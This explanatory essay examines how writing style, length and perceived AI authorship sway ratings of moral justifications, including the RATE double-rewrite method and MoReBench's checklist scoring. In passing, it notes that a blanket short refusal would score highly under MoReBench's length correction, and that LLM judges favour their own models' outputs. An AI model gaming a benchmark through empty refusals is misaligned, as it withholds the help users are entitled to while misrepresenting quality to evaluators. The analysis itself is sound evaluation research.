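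Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, gave a verdict and a short justification for each scenario. Each new participant then read about 45 of these responses, some from people and some from one of the models. For every response, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The researchers averaged the two agreement answers into one score.

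Participants agreed more with the humans when there were no moral stakes (d = 0.58) and more with the models in personal dilemmas (d = 0.49). The difference wasn't significant in impersonal dilemmas.

To "humanize" davinci-002's justifications, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They told it to keep the same meaning and ideas, use simple language, avoid abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters and make an occasional spelling mistake. They also gave it three random human justifications to imitate in length and phrasing. GPT-3.5 made too many spelling mistakes, so the researchers corrected about 20% of them with software. The rewritten texts then didn't differ significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos.

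Another 77 people read the rewritten justifications mixed with the human ones. In personal dilemmas, they did not significantly prefer either source. The size of the preference differed among the three groups of readers, who had seen davinci-002's original texts, its rewritten texts, or davinci-003's texts (F(2,227) = 7.32, p < 0.001). Which texts they had seen explained about 6% of the variation in preferences (η² = 0.06). Rewriting made no significant difference in the other two kinds of scenario.

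Davinci-002 may have had little advantage for the cruder style to remove. The preference for its texts in personal dilemmas wasn't significant even before the rewrite (t = 1.92, d = 0.31). The significant result, which seems to show that the rewrite removed the model's advantage, comes from a test that includes davinci-003, whose texts weren't rewritten and were clearly preferred in personal dilemmas (d = 0.67).

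A rough calculation compares davinci-002 before and after. The t-value for the remaining preference was 0.94. If the two groups' answers varied by about the same amount, the test statistic for the change is the difference between the t-values divided by √2:

(1.92 − 0.94) / √2 ≈ 0.7

Significance usually requires a value of about 2. The result would just reach 2.0 if the remaining 0.94 were a preference for the humans instead of the model. So the evidence that rewriting changed readers' preferences at all is weak to borderline.

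The verdicts are another problem, because half of the agreement score is agreement with the yes or no. Davinci-003 was less likely than the human authors to endorse harm in personal dilemmas, so readers who also rejected that harm would have agreed with its verdicts more often, regardless of how its justifications were written. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the article, also reports that the models' verdicts could differ from people's. Comparing only justifications with the same verdict would have removed this effect.

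The rewrite also changed more than style. At 120 characters, a defense of Mara might read:

> It was ok becuase her neighbor had to get to the hospital and thats more important than helping someone move.

The rewritten version leaves out both Tom's reliance on her promise and the lack of another driver. An instruction to avoid abstract concepts could also remove a principle, such as the equal value of every life. If readers liked davinci-002's rewritten justifications less, the loss of reasons may have affected their ratings more than the loss of polish.

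The experiment also doesn't show how a rewriter would treat an uncertain verdict. Before anyone rated the texts, the researchers removed answers such as "it depends" and those that argued both sides without choosing one. They removed 58 of the 3,600 responses in the davinci-002 set and 180 of the 3,600 in the davinci-003 set. This was sensible because the study needed yes-or-no answers, but it left fewer of the hedged texts that are hardest to rewrite faithfully.

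The researchers also sorted the responses by length, typos and use of the first person, and tested whether these features predicted agreement. Only use of the first person did so significantly, and only in the rewritten texts. According to the abstract, however, cues including length, typos and first-person pronouns "influenced both detection and agreement". The results support an effect of length and typos on detection, but not on agreement.

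Length and typos could still matter despite this null result, since opposing effects can cancel out. But given this result and the weak evidence from the rewrite, the experiment is a poor basis for saying that readers preferred the models because of their style.

Readers tended to disagree with texts that used the words "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with texts that used "murder". They seem to have been responding more to the content than to the wording, because someone who writes about saving lives is often defending the sacrifice of one person for several, which many readers rejected. Replacing "save five lives" with a less familiar phrase would show whether the words matter apart from the argument.

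### Who readers think wrote the text

The experiment gives stronger evidence that style could also affect ratings by changing who readers think wrote the text. Readers more often guessed that an AI had written a text when it was longer, had no typos or didn't use "I" or "my". They also agreed less with justifications they attributed to an AI, regardless of who had written them. Averaged over davinci-002 and davinci-003, the effect size was 0.67 when there were no moral stakes, 0.31 in impersonal dilemmas and 0.50 in personal ones.

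A model's polished style could both raise and lower its ratings in the same experiment. Readers may follow the argument more easily, but they may also recognize that a machine wrote it and trust it less. Rewriting the text to sound more like a person's would remove both effects, so the overall rating might hardly change.

The effect on agreement through perceived authorship could also be too small to detect by looking at one feature at a time. Suppose correcting typos raises the share of readers who attribute a text to AI from 40% to 60%, and that this belief lowers their agreement by 10 percentage points. Overall agreement would fall by only 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. Typos could then have a clear effect on guesses about the author and no detectable effect on agreement, as in these results.

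It is less certain that believing a machine wrote a justification lowers agreement with it, because Garcia and colleagues recorded readers' beliefs but didn't assign them. Readers may instead have concluded that a machine wrote a justification because they found it cold or unconvincing. They knew that the set included AI text and earned a small bonus for each correct guess, so they had a reason to look for clues and may have taken a bad argument for one.

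Readers agreed less with texts they believed were written by AI (d = 0.40) even after the texts were humanized, which made the author much harder to guess. In personal dilemmas, accuracy fell below 60%, where chance is 50%. Because readers could rarely tell which texts the AI had written, worse reasoning by the AI can hardly explain the lower agreement. However, readers may have attributed texts to AI because they disliked them.

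The experiment by Meincke and colleagues gives better evidence of the causal direction, because truthful labels made people less likely to choose GPT-4's advice. A label identifies the author much more clearly than missing typos do, so style probably has a smaller effect through perceived authorship than a label does.

This effect depends on readers thinking about AI. Almost nobody in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues suspected a machine, so distrust of AI can hardly have influenced those ratings. It could influence many ratings in an experiment where participants are told that some texts are by AI, like the one by Garcia and colleagues. Style might therefore appear to help models in the first kind of experiment and make no difference in the second, even if the texts were the same.

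Asking readers to guess the author after they have rated the texts is also a useful check on style normalization. If they do no better than chance, little recognizable style remains. The humanized texts failed this check. The researchers had matched length and typos but not the first person, which people use more than models do, and readers still relied on it (d = 1.09). Readers also still took typos as a sign of a human author, even though typos no longer distinguished human texts from model texts.

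The reasons given in a rewritten text can also reveal its author, so correct guesses about authorship don't always mean that some of the original style remains. In the rewritten texts, words such as "sacrificing" and "save" were still associated with AI authorship. If models do appeal to consequences more often in such cases, a faithful rewrite would not hide that difference.

### Rewriting twice

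Even careful rewriting introduces unintended changes. If GPT-4o rewrites a student's text, it will usually correct the spelling even when not asked to. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of the corrected spelling as well as the intended change. Reber and colleagues designed the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) to remove this error. They rewrite each text twice and compare only the two rewritten versions.

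Suppose a researcher wants to know how an academic style affects the rating of a plain justification:

1. Rewrite the plain text in an academic style.
2. Rewrite the academic version back into a plain style.
3. Subtract the rating of the second rewrite from that of the first.

For a text that starts out academic, the order is reversed, and the researcher again subtracts the plain version's rating from the academic one's. In the notation used earlier, with s₁ for academic style and s₀ for plain style, the estimate for a text that starts out plain is

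R(text → s₁) − R(text → s₁ → s₀)

The style effect is the average of these differences over many texts. The formula doesn't include the original's rating. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so if it always corrects spelling, the correction cancels out.

For example, one film review in the experiment on opening vowels began with "It" and was full of typos, and the reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by 2.0 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the typos stayed out and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an estimated effect of zero for the vowel.

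Reber and colleagues also tested the method on length, using a classifier that estimates whether a film review is positive. Length should have little effect on its scores. The researchers selected sets of 9,374 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a larger effect of length, and the single rewrite gave a more negative estimate. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero.

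The double-rewrite method can change how well an attempted correction appears to have worked. The reward model NCSOFT was meant to fix several biases in another model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. The double-rewrite estimate showed less improvement than the simple comparison suggested, and NCSOFT may have started to penalize complex answers.

The errors cancel if two assumptions hold. The first is that unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds for typo correction if GPT-4o corrects typos equally often when making a text academic and when making it plain. The second is that these changes add the same amount to the score whatever the style and content of the text. This fails if correct spelling raises the score of an academic text more than that of a plain one.

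The first assumption is especially doubtful for moral justifications. An academic rewrite of Mara's case might turn Tom's reliance into "a legitimate expectation" and add that promises create obligations. If the plain rewrite keeps the added point in simpler words, both versions contain it and its effect cancels out. If the plain rewrite drops it, the academic version has an extra reason, and the method counts the effect of that reason as an effect of style. Changing the length is even riskier, because a rewriter is likely to add points when lengthening a text and cut them when shortening it.

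A lost hedge is a different kind of error because it can affect both rewrites equally. If the first rewrite removes "probably", the second, which is based on the first, will lack it too. Both versions then sound equally certain, so the loss doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the researcher has measured the effect of style on ratings of a more confident argument than the author made. The content check should therefore compare the rewrites with each other and with the original.

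Reber and colleagues say that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective, though they didn't find it very difficult in practice. Rewrites of moral arguments are probably harder to judge than rewrites of film reviews, since two readers may disagree about whether the phrase "a legitimate expectation" adds a reason. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough to repeat with different instructions, at least when a reward model does the rating. Human ratings of that many texts would cost far more.

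The double rewrite measures only the effect of style. To estimate a model's residual advantage in quality, a researcher would still have to compare the human's and the model's reasons in the same style. Rewriting errors would then cancel only if the rewriter treated both sources alike. A student's text has more to correct and perhaps more gaps to fill, so the rewriter might improve the student's argument while leaving the model's almost unchanged.

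## Grading against a checklist of reasons

Checklist grading replaces the broad question of how good a justification is with many narrow questions. The rater answers yes or no to separate criteria, such as whether the text mentions that Tom was relying on Mara, and a formula turns the answers into a score. A text gets no points for merely sounding wise, because no criterion covers that. With length matching, statistical adjustment and rewriting, raters still answer the broad question.

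Here is an invented checklist for Mara's case, applied to the plain version of her defense.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that Tom was relying on Mara | +3 | Yes |
| Notes that nobody else could drive the neighbor | +2 | Yes |
| States which consideration matters more | +3 | Yes |
| Says what Mara now owes Tom | +2 | No |
| Claims that promises to friends don't matter | −2 | No |

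The weights add up to 12 if we ignore the minus sign. The plain version earns 8 points for the three good criteria it meets and 2 for avoiding the bad one, so it scores 10 out of 12, or 83%. The padded, polished, hedged and authoritative versions give the same reasons and should get the same score. A version that also offered Tom Mara's next free Saturday would score 100%.

That extra sentence is an improvement, but it also shows why checklists can reward length. Each sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, and when few criteria deduct points, a writer risks little by mentioning everything.

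### How MoReBench scores a text

The main example of this method for moral reasoning is *MoReBench*, which has 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed every list. Each criterion has a nonzero weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 marks a point without which an answer is fundamentally flawed, and −3 marks an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. Fewer than one in ten criteria have a negative weight.

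The scoring rule is the one used for Mara:

score = 100 × (weights of good criteria met + sizes of bad criteria avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

An answer that meets every good criterion and no bad ones scores 100, and one that meets every bad criterion and no good ones scores 0. The formula printed in the article doesn't quite match this description, but Zhu and Lazar describe the same rule in their reanalysis.

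The grader is a language model, GPT-oss-120b, which is given an answer and one criterion and replies only yes or no. The researchers compared its replies with an expert's on 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria. They used macro-F1, which averages how well the yeses and the noes match the expert's, with 100 for a perfect match. The model scored 77.2 and a second expert scored 74.9, so the model matched the first expert about as well as the second expert did.

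This is less reassuring than it sounds. The article reports a kappa of 0.75 for the two experts, but a macro-F1 of 75 normally goes with a kappa of about 0.5, so they may have agreed less than reported. The check also used only answers by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Accuracy was about equal on all three, but the check couldn't show whether the judge scores models' prose more generously than people's.

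### Points for mentioning things

The largest group of criteria (38.58%) rewards identifying moral considerations and assumptions. Another 24.21% concern the logic connecting the considerations, 16.11% helpful recommendations, 13.08% clear reasoning, and 7.87% avoiding harmful advice.

The share of criteria that reward mentioning something is probably larger than 38.58%. One scenario is about whether a Himalayan research expedition should turn back because a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. Its checklist has 20 criteria. Seven are labeled as logic, and an answer can meet all seven by naming possible consequences, such as lost grant funding or damage to the researchers' reputations. Only a few of the 20 cover how the answer reaches its conclusion, so an answer could earn most of the points while weighing the considerations badly.

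The researchers tested whether the checklists detect better reasoning. Some of the experts who wrote high-quality answers for 30 of the scenarios also wrote low- and medium-quality ones, all around 500 words long:

- **Low:** reasoning like an average middle schooler's, with a quick decision that ignores important considerations.
- **Medium:** reasoning like a college student's, with more sophisticated vocabulary but limited depth.
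- **High:** reasoning like a trained philosopher's, with a thorough analysis and a well-justified recommendation.

The three levels received significantly different scores. Because the lengths were similar, this is good evidence that checklist scores depend on something other than length. The scores may still partly reflect style, because the instructions changed the vocabulary along with the reasoning.

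The medium answers are the most useful for that question because they were supposed to sound more sophisticated than they were. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the checklists have trouble distinguishing medium-quality from high-quality reasoning. If so, they can catch a careless answer but may miss a polished, shallow one, the kind that style is most likely to help.

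### Points per thousand characters

The researchers recognized that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so they also report a corrected score, called MoReBench-Hard:

corrected score = mean score × 1,000 / mean length in characters

Suppose one model averages 60 points with answers of 2,000 characters, and another averages 45 points with answers of 1,000 characters. The correction lowers the first model's score to 60 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 30 and leaves the second's at 45, so the second model now ranks higher.

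The results for the actual models were similar. The researchers graded 14 of them on 500 scenarios, scoring their final answers and their thinking traces (the working a model writes before answering, or a summary of it). The final answers are closer than the traces to the justifications that people rate. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Mean length of final answer | Score | Rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
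|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5,995 | 77.6 | 1 | 12.9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4,802 | 75.6 | 2 | 15.7 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6,398 | 75.0 | 4 | 11.7 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4,019 | 73.2 | 7 | 18.2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2,274 | 65.5 | 13 | 28.8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,069 | 63.4 | 14 | 30.6 | 1 |

The two lowest-scoring models became the two highest. In the ranking of thinking traces, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from tenth to first and Qwen3-30B fell from first to eighth.

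For final answers, the corrected ranking is almost the same as a ranking from shortest to longest. The eight models with the shortest answers are in exactly that order, and the other six differ from it only by three swaps between neighbors. The original scores ranged only from 63.4 to 77.6, while the longest answers were about three times as long as the shortest, so dividing score by length gives a result that mostly reflects length.

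#### Why proportional growth is a bad assumption

The formula compares answers by points per character, so an answer twice as long needs twice as many points to rank equally. This is unreasonable because the most obvious considerations come first and an answer can earn credit for each only once, so later paragraphs can't contribute as much as earlier ones. The scale also stops at 100, so a model with 60 points at 2,000 characters couldn't match that ratio at 4,000, where it would need 120 points.

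The benchmark's own results don't fit the assumption either. A straight line fitted to the 14 models' average final scores against response length rises by about 2 points per extra 1,000 characters, and nearly all of that rise comes from the low scores of the two Claude models. Under the formula, a model with the average score and length would need almost 15 extra points to justify another 1,000 characters. The models differ in more than length, so 2 points is only a rough estimate of the effect of length, but it is far below 15.

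As a result, the correction can lower a writer's score for adding a good reason. If the model with 45 points adds a 500-character paragraph that answers an important objection, its uncorrected score might rise to 60, but its corrected score would fall from 45 to 40.

At the other extreme, the correction rewards saying almost nothing. Based on how common each weight is, a response earns roughly 10 points on average by avoiding the bad criteria. A model that gave every dilemma the same harmless 50-character refusal could therefore score about 10 before the correction and 200 after it.

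The researchers instead justify the formula by arguing that people must often decide moral questions in limited time, so models should think efficiently as well as thoroughly. Points per character is a defensible measure of efficiency, but it doesn't estimate how good the answers would be at equal length. The regression used for AlpacaEval at least estimates the effect of length from the data, while this formula fixes it in advance.

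Correcting for length can change whether models or experts score higher. On the uncorrected checklist, the experts' high-quality answers scored 53 and the models' final answers averaged 72.3. But 500 words is roughly 3,000 characters, and the models averaged 4,926. Correcting the experts' score would give about 18, slightly above the models' corrected average of 16.2.

Length probably doesn't explain the whole uncorrected gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4 with answers shorter than the experts'. The comparison is rough because the experts wrote about 30 scenarios and the models answered 500. The experts may also have focused on one good argument instead of covering everything that might be on a checklist they hadn't seen.

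A simpler solution would be to ask every author for answers of the same length and leave the scores uncorrected. The researchers asked for about 500 words when they collected answers to check the judge, but not in the main test.

### Criteria that ask for too much

A low score can also result from a flawed checklist. Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the experts' criteria are too specific. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should cover something most good answers would include, not a step in one particular argument. In a case about a person deciding whether to take medication, one criterion requires the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward", a point that a good answer could easily leave out.

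GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios and rewrote those that failed the requirement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria. For instance, an answer now meets the medication criterion if it addresses the practical implications of declining treatment. The same answers were then graded again.

Rewriting some of the criteria raised the mean score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers had not changed. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Among five models examined more closely, the average for the three stronger ones rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and stayed at about 87 on the unchanged criteria.

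Small differences in wording can affect whether an answer passes, even when two criteria cover nearly the same point. In a scenario about taking a German shepherd to college, one human-written criterion was whether the answer "honestly assesses" if a small dorm room is a suitable and humane environment. GPT-5.4's answer failed it but passed a model-written criterion on whether the answer considered the dog's welfare and whether dorm or campus life would suit it. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met 81.4% of the human-written criteria and 89.4% of the matching model-written ones.

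So the wording of a checklist can lower a score, just as the style of a text can raise one. But the 18.4-point increase doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because some rewrites changed what the answer had to contain. One criterion was originally about the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version is about the significance of the therapist's recommendation, which is a different and easier point to make.

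The rewritten criteria also distinguish less between answers. Strong models meet 96% of them and much smaller models meet 94%, so the criteria can show that an answer covers the basics but not which answer is best. The gap between the highest and lowest total scores fell from 11.7 to 7.6 points. General criteria may also be easier to satisfy with general sentences, which would favor the vague, uncommitted style that reward models already seem to score highly.

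Another of their experiments suggests that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the answer's author overlooked something. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own checklist for 100 scenarios, the checklist covered 89.0% of the experts' points by weight, but the model's ordinary answers to the same scenarios scored only 70.9. The model could identify more considerations than its answers included. Leaving some out may be a failure or a sensible choice, but an answer loses points either way when the checklist gives points for each consideration.

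A benchmark's design can also lower scores. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve frontier models apply moral principles step by step. Follow-up experiments suggest that much of the models' poor performance came from the output format and the framing of the task rather than an inability to reason.

### Tone can still get in

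Neither the length correction nor the rewritten criteria test whether using a checklist keeps tone from affecting ratings. Zhu and Lazar changed the criteria while keeping the answers fixed. A test of tone would have to vary the tone of the answers while keeping the criteria fixed.

Some criteria deliberately include tone. The checklist for the Himalayan expedition assigns a weight of −3 to claiming that one option is universally correct and +3 to reaching a clear conclusion. A judge might apply the penalty to an answer that says "unquestionably permissible" and withhold the credit from one that says "probably permissible". Penalizing an overconfident claim can be fair, but it means the checklist is grading confidence instead of filtering it out.

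Tone could also influence answers to criteria unrelated to it. GPT-4o rejected correct but hedged answers in the EMBER benchmark, which shows that asking a yes-or-no question doesn't prevent this. Looking for specific faults doesn't prevent it either, since crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues marked fewer errors in authoritative texts.

These examples come from factual tasks, and moral criteria may leave even more room for interpretation. "Notes that Tom was relying on Mara" is easy to check, but "Weighs at least two competing values" is harder. A judge could give credit for the tone of a sentence such as "these considerations must be carefully balanced," which sounds like weighing but doesn't compare any values.

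*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* also provides direct evidence that checklists don't remove every bias of a language-model judge. Judges that graded against criteria still favored their own models' outputs, which shifted scores on a health benchmark by up to about 10 points. The experiment tested the effect of which model wrote the text, so it doesn't show how the judges would score a more confident or more polished version of the same answer.

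The five versions of Mara's defense would make a suitable test. A judge would grade each one against the same checklist, and the researcher would compare the answers criterion by criterion. If the word "unquestionably" changed only the answer about overconfidence, the checklist would be working as intended. If it changed the answer about whether the text mentions Tom's reliance on Mara, the judge would be reacting to tone.
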